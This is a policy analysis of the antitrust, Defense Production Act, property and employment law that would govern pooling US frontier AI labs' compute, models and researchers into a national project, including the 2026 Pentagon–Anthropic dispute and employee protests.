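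The agencies measure concentration by squaring each company's percentage share of the market and adding the squares. Under their 2023 merger guidelines, they presume harm if a merger raises this index by more than 100 points, to above 1,800. As a rough illustration, the five biggest American labs' shares of their combined compute at the end of 2025 give an index of about 2,200. A merger of OpenAI and Anthropic would raise it by about 1,100 points, to about 3,300, an increase eleven times the 100-point threshold. A court would more likely use shares of sales or users, and it might count Chinese and open-weight models as competitors. But it is hard to find a plausible market in which a merger of two of the top three labs looks harmless.

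Private lawsuits add to a company's risk. Anyone who proves an injury from an antitrust violation can collect treble damages, or three times the loss, so $1 billion in losses to subscribers would become a $3 billion judgment. State attorneys general can also sue, even if the federal government decides not to. A president who wanted the labs to merge could tell the Justice Department not to object, and could probably get the federal waiting period cut short, but California could still sue to block the deal.

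### What carries over to pooling for speed

The most serious legal objection to a pause largely disappears if the labs want to build something together. A joint training run produces a model, so it looks like joint research, which courts normally judge under the rule of reason. The subscribers' claim of harm would also be much weaker, because they complain that progress will be slower than it would have been under competition, and a joint project would be meant to speed it up.

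A national project might still limit output in practice. If Alder and Birch, the hypothetical companies from the earlier example, agreed to shut down their chatbots for six months to free chips for training, customers would lose two competing products at once. The labs could also agree not to train rival models during the joint run. Either agreement would be hard to distinguish from the kind that courts condemn without considering any justification. The labs would be safer if each decided independently how many chips to contribute and what to do with the rest.

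Other parts of the 2026 case apply to pooling with little change, since the labs would still be making an agreement, exchanging secrets and risking treble damages. Gomez's objection would be stronger, because pooling the largest labs' chips and weights would put smaller companies further behind than shared safety rules would.

The administration's reply is weaker evidence, because officials were responding to companies that wanted to slow down, under a president who wanted them to press ahead. In a national project, the request would come from the government itself. Blanche told Bloomberg that the Justice Department's job was to support "whatever policies the President wants to put into place", which suggests that federal opposition could end quickly if the president favored a merger.

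#### Shared access

Lending chips is the form of pooling with the least antitrust risk. Anthropic's lease of Colossus 1 is legally an ordinary purchase of a service, even though the seller is a competitor. If one lab rents some of its chips to a rival and keeps training its own models on the rest, a plaintiff would have little basis for an antitrust claim.

The risk rises if Alder also promises to stop competing. OpenAI's charter has long committed it to "stop competing with and start assisting" a responsible project that comes close to building AGI first. Felstead (2026), in *How Antitrust Can Promote AI Safety Collaborations*, notes that a company can stop competing on its own, but that assisting a rival presumably requires the rival's consent. A court might then see two rivals agreeing that one of them will stop making products. The charter is vague about when the clause applies, and OpenAI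 may never use it, but it is probably the clearest pooling commitment any frontier developer has made. It combines a low-risk promise to help with a high-risk promise to withdraw.

#### Joint run

A joint run has a stronger defense than a pause, but the labs would have to share far more than under a lease, including unreleased models. In 2025 OpenAI and Anthropic tested each other's models for safety but used only models already released, possibly because unreleased ones would have drawn more scrutiny. *Enabling Frontier Lab Collaboration to Mitigate AI Safety Risks* (Felstead, 2025) includes resource pooling among the kinds of cooperation that antitrust fears may deter. However, the paper is discussing pooling for safety work, and a shared frontier model would have far more commercial value than a shared safety test.

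Much would depend on how many labs took part. Until December 2024, federal guidelines on collaboration among competitors included a "safety zone" for joint research. An ordinary research venture generally qualified if at least three other independent efforts had the assets and the incentive to do comparable research. If regulators counted only the five big American developers, two could have pooled and still qualified, because three would have remained outside. A venture of three would have left only two outside, so it would have needed a fuller defense or a regulator willing to count Chinese labs. A project that included all five would have left no large American competitor pursuing that line of research independently.

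The labs would also have to decide who could sell the finished model. Plaintiffs would find it harder to show harm if each lab received a copy of the weights and set its own prices. If the labs sold the model through one joint company at one price, their cooperation would extend well beyond research.

#### Full merger

Companies that fully merge cannot use the usual defense of joint research, that the participants still compete in everything else. The federal agencies, the states or private plaintiffs could challenge the merger under the Clayton Act, and the merged company would have to defend a permanent loss of competition. Congress could authorize the merger by statute. Without a statute, the president could stop the federal agencies from opposing it, but could not stop the states or private plaintiffs.

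The same reasoning makes mergers a poor fit for a temporary emergency. Two companies can end a joint run in an afternoon, at least in theory, but separating them takes far longer once they have combined their staff, contracts and shareholders.

### The research act, guidance and new legislation

The National Cooperative Research and Production Act offers the easiest protection for a joint training run. Congress passed it in 1984, when American companies feared that antitrust suits were holding back joint research, and later extended it to production. Courts must judge a qualifying venture under the rule of reason. If the participants notify the Justice Department and the FTC within 90 days of signing, a successful plaintiff can recover only actual damages instead of three times that amount. The losing side may also have to pay the winner's legal fees, which discourages weak suits.

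Felstead thinks well-drafted safety collaborations could qualify, because the act covers experiments, prototype testing and the exchange of research information. Training a new model together fits that description at least as well. The act excludes agreements to restrict output, so it would not protect a pause. Felstead has proposed amending it to allow pauses tied to a specific danger.

The act also generally excludes terms that require a participant to share inventions or products that the venture did not create, or that stop a participant from doing other research. A joint project to train a new model from scratch would largely avoid these exclusions, but one that required OpenAI to hand over the weights of an existing model and Google to stop training its own would run into them. The act therefore covers pooling compute better than pooling weights, and it offers little help to a project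 meant to end duplicate research.

Its biggest advantage is speed, because the labs could sign an agreement, notify the agencies and begin without prior approval. They could still lose a lawsuit, but the potential cost would be much lower.

Guidance from the Justice Department and the FTC could reduce the uncertainty further. The agencies withdrew their guidelines on collaboration in December 2024, arguing that they were out of date. Ferguson, then an ordinary commissioner, voted against the withdrawal. By June 2026 the agencies had opened a public inquiry into new guidelines, and several submissions asked them to protect cooperation on safety among AI labs.

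The labs could also describe a specific plan to the Justice Department and ask for a business review letter, in which the department says whether it intends to sue. During the pandemic in 2020, the agencies promised to answer urgent requests of this kind within seven days, so quick replies are possible when officials want to give them. One member of the Chamber's panel put an exclamation mark after "prompt" when asking for such replies, which suggests that they are usually slow. Guidance and letters show the labs how federal enforcers see a plan, but they do not bind state attorneys general or customers, and a later administration can take a different view.

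Miller argues in *4 Paths To AI Safety Coordination Amid Antitrust Debate* that existing routes already give the labs more room for joint safety work than the dispute over a waiver suggests. Miller is probably right about the exchange of test results. The argument is harder to make for a general slowdown or for a project that combines most of the country's leading labs.

A new statute would give the strongest protection, but how much pooling it allowed would depend on its wording. The best available example is the Schiff–Banks amendment, whose text appears in the *Congressional Record* for July 13, 2026. Its first exemption would let companies exchange information and assistance to deal with a listed AI security risk. Its second would let them coordinate a delay or limit on training or release, if they first notified the attorney general in writing and described both the risk and the restriction.

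Some of the amendment's wording could be read to permit a national project. The amendment defines assistance to include hardware, data and personnel, and the risks it lists include AI that a "covered nation" develops or deploys in a way that seriously threatens national security. A lab could argue that lending its chips and researchers to a common American model would mitigate that threat.

The argument would probably fail. The companies would have to act in good faith and for the "exclusive purpose" of dealing with the security risk, and no more than an insubstantial part of the assistance could serve any other purpose. They would also need internal controls on other uses and would have to prove in court that they met the test. A frontier model that the participants later sold to customers would fail it almost by definition. The exemption for exchanging assistance also rules out monopolizing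 a market. Congress would have to write a different law for pooling, and it was not moving quickly even on safety. John Thune, the Senate majority leader, said in September that getting anything done in the near term would be "challenging".

### A voluntary agreement under section 708

Section 708 of the Defense Production Act (DPA) already lets competitors that need to cooperate for national defense make a voluntary agreement with the government's approval, and gives them a defense against antitrust claims for what they do under it. Each company has to consent to the agreement, whereas a president can give orders under Title I of the act without a company's consent. Section 708 does not expire with the rest of the DPA, because Congress left it out of the act's termination clause.

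The procedure is slow by design:

1. The president finds that conditions may pose a direct threat to the national defense or to preparations for it. The president can hand the later work to a sponsor, an official whom the Senate has confirmed.
2. The sponsor consults the attorney general and the FTC chair at least ten days before approaching the companies, and gets the attorney general's approval to approach them.
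3. The sponsor's agency issues rules for making and carrying out agreements, again with the attorney general's approval. An agency that already has suitable rules can skip this.
4. The sponsor calls meetings, with at least seven days' public notice, to draft the agreement. The sponsor chairs them, officials from the Justice Department and the FTC attend, and someone keeps a full transcript. The sponsor can close a meeting to the public to protect secrets.
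5. The companies and the sponsor settle the text. They may add a plan of action, a more detailed document that sets out who will do what.
6. The sponsor certifies in writing that the agreement is necessary and sends a copy to Congress.
7. The attorney general, after consulting the FTC chair, finds in writing that no arrangement less harmful to competition could reasonably achieve the purpose. Once the attorney general has published this finding, the agreement can take effect.
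8. Both antitrust agencies monitor the companies' work. The agreement lapses after five years unless the government renews it.

The resulting defense is broader than anything the agencies could offer by letter. It covers civil and criminal cases and applies to state as well as federal antitrust laws, so companies can also use it against plaintiffs whom a friendly Justice Department cannot control. But a company that goes beyond the agreement loses its protection, and it has to prove in court that it followed the rules.

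Section 708 also gives a company a defense if it breaks a contract mainly because of something it did under the agreement in an emergency, although it must still try to limit the other side's losses. If Oracle diverted rented chips from a customer to a joint run, for example, the customer would have a harder time collecting damages. An antitrust exemption alone would not protect Oracle from the customer's claim.

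The attorney general's finding in step seven would probably shape the whole project. The finding would be fairly easy to make for shared access. The attorney general could approve a joint run only after explaining why the government could not get the same result by renting more chips for the leading lab. A full merger would be harder still to justify, since a joint run would almost always harm competition less. The five-year limit is also awkward for a merger, because the companies would have to plan for the end of their protection. Section 708 is best suited to a joint run with a defined purpose and an end date.

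The Department of Energy's nuclear-fuel consortium is a recent example of how long this takes. In May 2025 President Trump ordered the department to seek voluntary agreements with nuclear companies on the supply of reactor fuel. It issued an interim rule that year to govern the process, and the approvals came in April 2026, about eleven months after the order. The president supported the project from the start, and its participants wanted more fuel. AI labs would have more to negotiate because they would be pooling the assets they compete with.

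Delays can also occur before any such process begins. On June 11, 2026, a memo cleared the way for using section 708 for munitions, after an official had sought it for nine months. It took that long to get a single document for what is probably the least controversial use of a defense production law.

An emergency can shorten the timetable considerably. In 2020 the Federal Emergency Management Agency held its first public meeting about a medical supplies agreement on May 21, and the agreement took effect on August 17. It took about three months, when thousands of people were dying and the companies wanted to help. But the agency already had section 708 rules, and the companies did not have to show one another how they made their most valuable products.

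The Energy Department may now be able to reuse some of its work on nuclear fuel. It already works with AI companies through the Genesis Mission, so it is a natural sponsor for a joint training run. If the labs were willing and the president had made the opening finding, an agreement might take three months in a crisis and closer to a year in ordinary times. The labs could use that time to prepare their software and continue their own training runs. They would have to be careful about what they told one another before the official meetings began, because the antitrust defense covers steps taken to develop an agreement only if the companies follow the procedure.

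## The Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic

In February 2026 the Pentagon threatened to force Anthropic to accept terms it had refused. The dispute that followed is the closest the United States has come to testing whether the government could make a frontier developer hand over its model.

### From the ultimatum to the appeals

Anthropic's contract with the Pentagon prohibited using its model, Claude, for "lethal autonomous warfare" or "mass surveillance of Americans". The Pentagon had accepted both terms. But in January 2026, Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth ordered the department to put "any lawful use" language into all its AI contracts within 180 days. On February 24, Hegseth met Dario Amodei and gave Anthropic until February 27 to agree. According to *What the Defense Production Act Can and Can't Do to Anthropic* (Rozenshtein, 2026), Hegseth warned that the government could otherwise use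 the act to compel Anthropic to provide its technology on the Pentagon's terms.

Anthropic refused on February 26. Hegseth did not invoke the DPA. Instead, the administration labeled Anthropic a "supply chain risk", ordered federal agencies to cut ties with it, and told military contractors not to do even unrelated business with it. Hegseth made a formal finding of risk on March 3, and three days later the Pentagon's chief information officer gave the department 180 days to remove Anthropic's products, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Loses D.C. Circuit Case Over Claude Supply Label* (2026), which draws on the court's opinion.

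Rozenshtein had pointed out before the deadline passed that Hegseth was contradicting himself by calling Anthropic a supply-chain risk while threatening to use a law meant for technology the country cannot do without. The two measures also have opposite effects, since a ban removes a model from government systems and a national project would need to bring it in.

Anthropic challenged the government in two courts because the Pentagon had made two parallel designations. On August 27, Judge Rita Lin in California ruled for the company and called the designation "unlawful retaliation", according to *Judge rules Anthropic supply chain risk designation was ‘illegal and baseless’* (Kelley, 2026). Lin found that the Pentagon had acted because Anthropic publicly criticized the administration, not because of a credible threat. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) reports that the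 order permanently blocks the designation, the instruction to federal agencies and the limits on contractors, but that the Pentagon may still stop using Claude.

On September 25 the D.C. Circuit, the federal appeals court in Washington, ruled 2–1 for the government on the other designation, which rests on a 2018 law about the security of federal purchasing. The majority found "ample support" for the Pentagon's view that Claude posed a risk in its systems, including those that contractors run. Four days later Amodei signed the accord on superintelligence at the White House with the other AI executives.

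On October 13, Anthropic asked all the D.C. Circuit's judges to rehear the case. It argued that the ruling gives the defense secretary "virtually unchecked power" over contractors, according to Bot Mutiny's *Anthropic Seeks D.C. Circuit Rehearing on Pentagon Label* (2026). The petition was still pending on November 20. That day, Morse predicted in *The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?* (2026) that the full court would probably take the case, citing three major cases since 2018 in which it had reversed rulings for the executive.

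For now, the Pentagon can still lawfully press a company that wants defense work by threatening to exclude it. Other leading AI companies had reportedly accepted the Pentagon's terms for unclassified work before the deadline, and xAI had accepted them for classified work too. But Anthropic did not change its position, and it kept growing quickly without the Pentagon's business. Defense contracts are probably too small a part of the leading labs' business for losing them to force a lab into a national project.

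### What Title I allows

Rozenshtein infers that Hegseth was threatening to use Title I of the DPA. Title I lets the president require a company to fill government orders before those of its other customers, require any company capable of the work to accept and perform a contract, and allocate "materials, services, and facilities" on whatever conditions seem necessary for the national defense.

Federal agencies use the priority power routinely, including for software. A contractor that receives a priority order must place priority orders with its own suppliers for whatever it needs to fill that order. If the government hired one lab to train a national model, that lab could itself place priority orders for chips and data-centre time. Under the Commerce Department's rules, suppliers ordinarily have 10 or 15 working days to accept or reject such an order, depending on its rating, while a voluntary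 agreement takes at least three months.

The power to allocate is broader but largely untested. The government used it to ration copper and aluminum during the Korean War, and the first Trump administration and the Biden administration used it to redirect medical supplies during the pandemic. James Baker, a former chief judge of the military appeals court whom Rozenshtein cites, found that presidents had otherwise barely used it since the Korean War.

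The act also requires the president to make two findings before controlling the general distribution of a material in the civilian market. The material must be scarce and essential to national defense, and the government must be unable to meet its needs otherwise without seriously disrupting normal supply. AI chips would probably meet this test, since even the leading labs rent them from rivals. Model weights fit it poorly, because they are files that a developer can copy without running short.

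None of these powers makes the government the owner of a company's property. The original 1950 act included a power to requisition property, but Congress let it lapse in 1953. In April 1952, while that power still existed, President Truman seized most of the country's steel mills without following the procedure Congress had laid down. A federal judge ruled against the seizure three weeks later, and the Supreme Court agreed that June in *Youngstown Sheet & Tube v. Sawyer*. A president who tried to take over an AI lab by executive order would face that precedent and would no longer have the requisition power that Truman declined to use.

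### An existing product or a new one

Lawyers disagree about whether Title I lets the government compel a company to supply something it does not already make. The Federal Emergency Management Agency and the Department of Homeland Security have said it does. Baker thinks that if Congress had intended such a power, "it ought to be clearly stated in the law". The Commerce Department's rules partly support Baker, because they let a company reject an order for an item it does not supply or a service it does not perform, unless the department directs otherwise.

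The courts might also side with Baker. Under the major questions doctrine, judges expect clear authorization from Congress before the executive claims a vast new power. The Supreme Court recently used the doctrine to strike down most of the administration's emergency tariffs. The DPA is a stronger basis for government orders than the tariff law was, because its purpose is to direct industry, but the government's case weakens as a demand moves away from ordinary purchasing.

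Rozenshtein therefore asks whether a demand is for an existing product or a new one. Hegseth wanted Claude without the two restrictions in Anthropic's contract. The government could argue that this was an existing product on different terms, because the weights would be identical. Anthropic could reply that the restrictions were part of the service and that it did not sell an unrestricted Claude to anyone. Rozenshtein thinks neither argument is decisive, but that the broad wording of the allocation power slightly favors the government.

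An order to retrain Claude without its built-in safeguards would look much more like a demand for a new product. Rozenshtein compares it with the FBI's attempts in 2015 and 2016 to make Apple write software to unlock iPhones. A federal magistrate judge in New York rejected one of those attempts, but the comparison is limited because the FBI relied on a much weaker law. Forced retraining would also raise a free-speech issue, because the courts have not settled whether a company's choices about how to train a model count as its own expression.

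### Four demands a national project would make

Rozenshtein wrote about a single contract, and no court has ruled on anything like pooling. The answers below are inferences from the existing-or-new test, and he might not agree with them.

The government could most easily defend a demand for priority use of a data centre. Amazon, Microsoft, Google and Oracle already rent chips to outside customers, so the government would be asking for priority on a service they already sell. Such an order could also displace the labs that rent from these companies. If the government ordered enough chip time from Amazon and Google, for example, Anthropic could lose much of its compute without receiving an order itself. Washington could therefore pool much of the country's compute by dealing with a few owners, whether or not the labs agreed.

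A company that keeps its chips for itself would have a better case for refusing. The Commerce Department's rules let a supplier reject an order for something it produces only for its own use and has not sold in the past two years. If it has sold some, it has to accept orders up to roughly the amount it sold. On that reading, SpaceX made itself easier to compel when it leased Colossus 1 to Anthropic, because it could no longer say it used all its chips itself. The department could override this rule, or use the allocation power to make companies set aside part of their capacity for government orders.

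A copy of the weights is a harder case. The weights already exist as a file, and the DPA defines "materials" to include technical information that goes with the use of a product. But the labs sell access to their best models without releasing the weights, so a company could argue that the government was demanding something the company had never offered to anyone.

The government might do better to order priority access to a model than to demand its weights. Labs generally forbid customers to use a model's outputs to develop competing models, but the government could order access without that restriction. The lab leading the national project could then distill the model. Legally, such an order would be close to what Hegseth wanted in February, which was the same model on different terms. Distillation would be slower and less complete than getting the weights, but the order would be more likely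 to survive in court.

Title I gives little support to a demand for training code and methods, which labs do not sell. The government might instead use its power under Title VII of the act to collect information from industry. President Biden used that power in 2023 to make AI companies report on their training runs, safety tests and model weights. The president can disclose confidential information collected this way after determining that withholding it would be contrary to the national defense. Congress designed the power to study industry, so a court might doubt that it allows the government to give one lab's methods to another. Title VII is still probably the best route the DPA offers.

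The government would have the weakest case for demanding work on a joint model, which would be a new product by almost any definition. It could point out that the act's definition of "services" includes the development of critical technology, and a lab that had already built custom models under federal contracts would find it harder to deny offering that service. Even then, the order would bind the company but not its researchers, who could resign. Willful disobedience is a crime, but the maximum penalty is a year in prison and a $10,000 fine. A half-hearted effort would be hard to prosecute, because prosecutors could not easily show that a research team had withheld its best ideas.

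Compulsion would therefore work best for compute and worst for research. Using Title I alone, the government could give its chosen lab far more chips within weeks, but the result would be closer to shared access than to a joint run.

### Secrets, patents and contracts

A lab could also object that its weights and methods are its property. The Supreme Court's decision in *Ruckelshaus v. Monsanto* (1984) suggests that this objection would affect the cost of a transfer more than its legality.

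Monsanto had given the Environmental Protection Agency secret test data to register its pesticides, and Congress had let the agency use one company's data when it considered a rival's application. The court held that trade secrets are property under the Fifth Amendment, which requires the government to pay "just compensation" when it takes private property for public use. Using the data could be a taking if Monsanto had submitted it between 1972 and 1978, when the law promised confidentiality. But the court refused to stop the agency, because using the data served a public purpose even though rivals gained directly from it, and Monsanto could sue for compensation.

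If Congress authorized the government to copy one lab's weights and give them to another, the first lab, like Monsanto, could probably demand payment but not block the transfer as a taking. The government might even avoid paying. The court found no taking of data that Monsanto submitted after 1978, because the company knew by then how the agency might use it. Similarly, a lab that signed a future federal contract giving the government a right to its weights in an emergency would have a weak claim to compensation.

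The weights would be hard to price because nobody sells the weights of a leading model. A court might start with the cost of producing a replacement. At Anthropic, compute for work other than serving customers cost roughly $6 billion in the first half of 2026. The profits a lab would lose to a rival with the same model could be many times larger. But a project with an Apollo-sized budget could afford even tens of billions of dollars. A dispute over price need not delay the project, since owners usually sue for compensation after the government has taken their property.

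Patents would be less of an obstacle. Under 28 U.S.C. 1498, if the government, or a contractor working for it with its consent, uses a patented invention without a license, the patent's owner can sue the government for compensation but cannot get a court order to stop the use. The section has a similar rule for copyright, which covers computer code. The lab leading a national project could therefore use its rivals' patented techniques from the first day. The protection covers only work for the government, so the lab would probably need licenses before selling the model to the public. A more important limit is that the section does not oblige rivals to reveal their code, and labs keep their most valuable methods secret instead of patenting them.

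The main question about contracts with cloud owners is who pays if they are broken. Section 707 of the DPA protects a company from damages when it breaks a contract to comply with an order under the act. In *Eastern Air Lines v. McDonnell Douglas* (1976), a federal appeals court held that the government's demands for priority during the Vietnam War could excuse an aircraft maker's late delivery of airliners, even though officials often made those demands informally. A cloud company that moved a lab off its chips to make room for a national project would have a similar defense.

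Investors could cause more trouble for a lab that shared its weights voluntarily than for one that the government ordered to share them. In October 2025, for instance, Microsoft and OpenAI agreed that Microsoft would keep rights to OpenAI's models through 2032. Microsoft might object if OpenAI gave those models to a competitor for free, and other shareholders might sue the directors. A lab that wanted to join a national project might therefore prefer to be ordered to join, because obeying an order is easier to defend than giving away the company's main asset.

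Two legal barriers could stop a transfer completely. First, a court can block an order that goes beyond what Title I allows, because compensation is the remedy only for a taking that Congress has authorized. Rozenshtein expects a lab in this position to comply under protest and ask for a temporary restraining order, which courts can grant within days. Second, the Trade Secrets Act makes it a crime for federal officials to disclose a company's secrets unless the law authorizes it. In *Chrysler v. Brown* (1979), the Supreme Court held that this authority must come from Congress, directly or through a properly issued regulation. An official who had lawfully obtained Anthropic's training code could not pass it to OpenAI just because the president asked.

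Congress could remove both barriers with a clear statute, but it would be harder to compel the researchers to cooperate. Without their help, the recipients might struggle to use what they received.

### The renewal of the act

Title I was due to expire on September 30, 2026. Congress extended it to December 11 in section 2004 of a temporary spending law (Congressional Record, September 1). According to GovConWire's *New CR Blocks New Defense Production Starts*, the Senate passed the law 90–6 in August and the House later passed it 370–48. It took effect the next day. The extension lasts 72 days, whereas the renewals of 2014 and 2019 lasted five and six years, according to the Congressional Research Service's *Reauthorizing the Defense Production Act*.

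In early December the DPA was still in force, with less than a week to run. Federal funding was due to expire on the same day, and the senators negotiating over it expected another temporary law lasting until February or March (Trapnell, 2026, *December deadline to avoid US government shutdown looms*). That law would have to extend the DPA again to keep it in force.

The temporary funding is itself an obstacle to a national project, because it prevents the Pentagon from starting any project that had no money in the previous fiscal year. A priority order puts the government ahead of other customers, but the government still has to pay for what it buys. Until Congress passes a full budget or makes an exception, the Pentagon would probably have to buy chip time through an existing program.

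Congress is considering a longer renewal, the DPA Modernization Act of 2026, which would extend the act to September 30, 2031. The House Financial Services Committee approved the bill 41–0 in April. But nobody had introduced a matching Senate bill by mid-August, according to the Congressional Research Service's *The DPA Modernization Act of 2026* (2026). The bill would let the president use Title I only to address a national emergency the president has declared, a declared natural disaster or a public health emergency. Current law lets the president decide when the national defense requires using it.

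This change would hardly slow a president in a military crisis, who could declare a national emergency the same day. It would matter more in peacetime, when a president who wanted to repeat Hegseth's threat, or to pool the labs' chips simply to stay ahead of China, would have to declare an emergency and be ready to defend the order in court as a response to that emergency. The bill's changes to Title I would not settle whether the government can demand a new product, so the law on model weights and joint work would remain about as uncertain as it is now.

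If Congress let the act lapse on December 11, labs could still make a voluntary agreement, but the president would lose the power to put a national project's chip orders ahead of everyone else's.

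## The OpenAI staff letter and Google's merger of two labs

Even under the Defense Production Act, the president cannot order an AI researcher to keep working, because the Act's Title I priority power applies to "contracts or orders (other than contracts of employment)". A national project would therefore depend on people who could quit. The two best-documented cases of what happens to AI teams when control of their lab changes both date from 2023. Almost all of OpenAI's staff threatened to leave after the board fired the chief executive, and the board gave way within days. Google merged two of its own AI labs, which released their first joint model less than eight months later.

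### The revolt at OpenAI

On Friday, November 17, 2023, OpenAI's board fired Sam Altman and removed Greg Brockman, another co-founder, as chair. Brockman then quit. Altman tried to return over the weekend, but on Sunday night the board appointed Emmett Shear, a co-founder of the streaming service Twitch, as interim chief executive.

The staff's open letter appeared on Monday. More than 650 people had signed it by late morning and more than 737 by evening, according to McKay in *OpenAI Employees Revolt, Demanding Board Resignation and Altman Reinstatement*. The Irish Times' *OpenAI board stands firm in face of staff revolt* (2023) reports that 747 of 770 employees, or 97 percent, had signed by the end of the day. The signers wanted the directors to resign and Altman and Brockman to return. Mobile World Live adds that they asked for two new independent directors, Bret Taylor and Will Hurd.

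If the board refused, the signatories would leave for Microsoft, which had offered on Sunday to hire anyone from OpenAI. The head of Salesforce offered to match their salaries if they moved there, and an investor told reporters that rivals were "crawling all over" the staff. Even Ilya Sutskever, the chief scientist and one of the directors who had fired Altman, signed the letter.

On Monday the board was still willing to see whether staff would quit. Late on Tuesday it agreed to take Altman back, four days after firing him and less than two days after the letter appeared. The staff did not get everything they wanted. Taylor became chair, but Hurd did not join the board, and Adam D'Angelo, one of the directors they wanted removed, stayed.

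Besides the letter, the board faced pressure from investors, who were exploring a lawsuit. Many employees also expected to sell shares soon at a valuation of about $86 billion, so they had a financial reason to want the old management back. But their threat to leave was unusually believable, because few people could do the work and they would take what they had learned from past training runs with them. Microsoft already supplied OpenAI's chips and had a license to its models, so the staff could have resumed much of the same work there. The board would have kept a company with valuable files but hardly anyone who knew how to build the next model.

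### Would it work against the government?

If the government controlled every large cluster in the country, no American company could make an offer like Microsoft's. Researchers could still resign, but many would probably hesitate, because they would have to give up frontier work, move abroad or join a firm with far fewer chips. A threat to resign would also be less effective, because the government would not have to worry about the same team building a better model at a rival company.

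But that depends on complete control. If a project combined only the leading labs' chips, Amazon, Microsoft and others would still have enough hardware and could employ a large breakaway team unless the government ordered them not to.

Being scarce would still help researchers. *Inside the AI industry's grassroots rebellion* (Curi, 2026) reports that competition for staff in 2025 pushed pay packages for the most sought-after researchers into the hundreds of millions of dollars. Someone with that much money can stop working. The government would keep the weights and code, so a walkout would slow work on new models but would not shut down existing ones.

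It is becoming harder to judge how much a pooled project's research would slow if staff refused to join. By June 2026 Claude was writing more than 80 percent of Anthropic's code, according to Axios' *AI labs face prisoner's dilemma as momentum grows for safety slowdown*. People still supply many of the ideas and choose the direction of research. As models take over more of that work too, a project could manage with fewer willing people, and a letter like the one OpenAI staff signed in 2023 would have less effect.

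American law lets employees quit. The Thirteenth Amendment prohibits involuntary servitude, and in *Bailey v. Alabama* (1911) the Supreme Court struck down a state law that in effect punished workers for quitting after they had taken an advance on their wages. Courts also generally will not order an employee to perform a personal service contract. Military conscription is an exception, but the government's authority to draft people lapsed in 1973 and Congress would have to restore it.

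California, where most of the leading labs are based, voids almost all non-compete clauses, including those signed in other states. A researcher can leave OpenAI and immediately join a rival, as long as they do not take code or confidential documents. British courts, however, will enforce a reasonable non-compete clause, which could restrict staff at Google DeepMind's large London office.

California's rule would help a government pool teams without merging companies, because the government could hire people from all of them. Paying 300 researchers an average of $10 million each for a year would cost $3 billion, a little over 1 percent of an Apollo-sized budget. The recruits would bring their skills and judgment but could not lawfully bring their former employers' files.

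Foreign researchers are often in a weaker position. Someone on an H-1B work visa who resigns usually has at most 60 days to find another sponsor, change status or leave the United States. If the government had absorbed most of the companies that could sponsor them, some would stay because they couldn't find another sponsor.

A war could change people's attitudes as well as their options. During the Manhattan Project, the physicist Joseph Rotblat left Los Alamos for reasons of conscience, but hardly anyone followed. In July 1945, 70 scientists on the project signed Leo Szilard's petition asking President Truman not to use the bomb on Japan unless the surrender terms had been made public and Japan had refused them. The signers had helped build the bomb but objected to a way it might be used. Much of the dissent at AI labs in 2026 was also about how others would use the staff's work.

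### What staff objected to in 2026

During the Pentagon's dispute with Anthropic in February, employees of Google and OpenAI published an open letter called "We Will Not Be Divided". *Open Letter from Google and OpenAI Employees Raises Concerns* (2026) counts 573 signatories from Google and 93 from OpenAI as of February 28. *Google and OpenAI employees back Anthropic in a legal fight* (Nolan, 2026) puts the total at nearly 900 by March 10.

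The letter's signers asked their companies not to let their models be used for mass surveillance of Americans or for "autonomously killing people without human oversight", as The Decoder quotes the letter. They might still accept plenty of other national work. More than 30 employees of OpenAI and Google DeepMind, including Google's chief scientist, Jeff Dean, also filed a court brief in support of Anthropic. They argued that punishing a leading AI company would damage American competitiveness, which suggests they don't object to all involvement with the government.

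OpenAI signed a deal with the Pentagon anyway, and Caitlin Kalinowski, its head of hardware and robotics, resigned over it. After staff and customers protested, Altman apologized for a "sloppy and opportunistic" deal and promised to renegotiate parts of it. The staff got the terms softened, but the work continued.

Google conceded less to its employees. On April 27, more than 600 of them demanded that the company turn down a deal for classified military work, according to AFP's *600 Google staff urge CEO to reject classified military AI contract* (2026). More than 20 of them were directors or vice presidents. Bloomberg's *Google Signs Deal to Allow AI in Classified Military Work* (2026) reports that Google signed the deal at four o'clock that afternoon.

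In 2018, thousands of Google employees protested against Project Maven, in which the company helped the Pentagon analyze drone footage, and Google chose not to renew the contract. Nolan (2026), in *Employee revolt once forced Google to back off on military contracts*, gives several reasons why staff had less influence this time. Layoffs had made people more cautious, Google had closed many of the internal mailing lists staff had used to organize, and its competitors had already accepted similar terms. If one lab's staff object to a contract that every other lab has signed, management can tell them that refusing will change nothing. The managers of a national project that included all the labs could tell all of its staff the same thing.

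Staff at DeepMind's British offices voted to join two unions, with 98 percent of ballots in favor, according to The Next Web. In May, Google declined to recognize the unions voluntarily but agreed to mediated talks (Alliance News, *Google rejects DeepMind UK staff move to unionise, offers talks*, 2026). One DeepMind researcher told Nolan that colleagues worried about uses of their work that they could not see or check. In a secret national project, that worry would extend to all their work, so the April protest is probably a better guide than the February letter to who might refuse to join.

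The largest petition, "Pacing the Frontier", appeared on July 28. A copy of that day's list (akrolsmir, 2026, *Pacing the Frontier*) has 1,134 names, 267 of them anonymous. Anthropic had 533 signatories, OpenAI 330, Google 191 and Meta 62. The total had passed 1,300 by early September.

The signatories wanted the US government to support international work on technology and rules that could control the pace of automated AI development (thezvi, *Frontier Lab Employee Open Letter*). They did not ask any company to slow down immediately (Nolan, 2026, *More than 1,200 AI workers across Anthropic, DeepMind, OpenAI, and Meta*). The letter also had support from company leaders. Dario Amodei and the chief scientists of OpenAI and Meta signed it, and Altman said OpenAI had helped with the wording.

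The petition nevertheless raises a harder problem for a national project than the military letters do. Its signatories fear that AI will improve faster than people can control it, and a project meant to beat China would try to speed up that improvement. Alex Zhao, an OpenAI researcher who signed, compared the race to the Manhattan Project and warned that governments afraid of falling behind might tolerate catastrophic risks. But the signatories also wanted the US government's help, and some might willingly join a government project that had the authority to slow down.

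Several researchers went further and resigned. *AI safety shake-up* (Barrett, 2026) describes departures from OpenAI and Anthropic within one week in February. On September 7 Jacob Coxon left Anthropic, writing that AI companies were "gambling with our lives". *Anthropic researcher resigns, warning that AI companies are 'gambling with our lives'* (Nolan, 2026) reports that two senior colleagues, Evan Hubinger and Samuel Marks, publicly backed parts of the warning but kept their jobs. Amodei's essay calling for a slowdown came five days after Coxon's post, a sequence noted in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety* (Huamani and Chan, 2026), though Amodei may already have been planning the essay.

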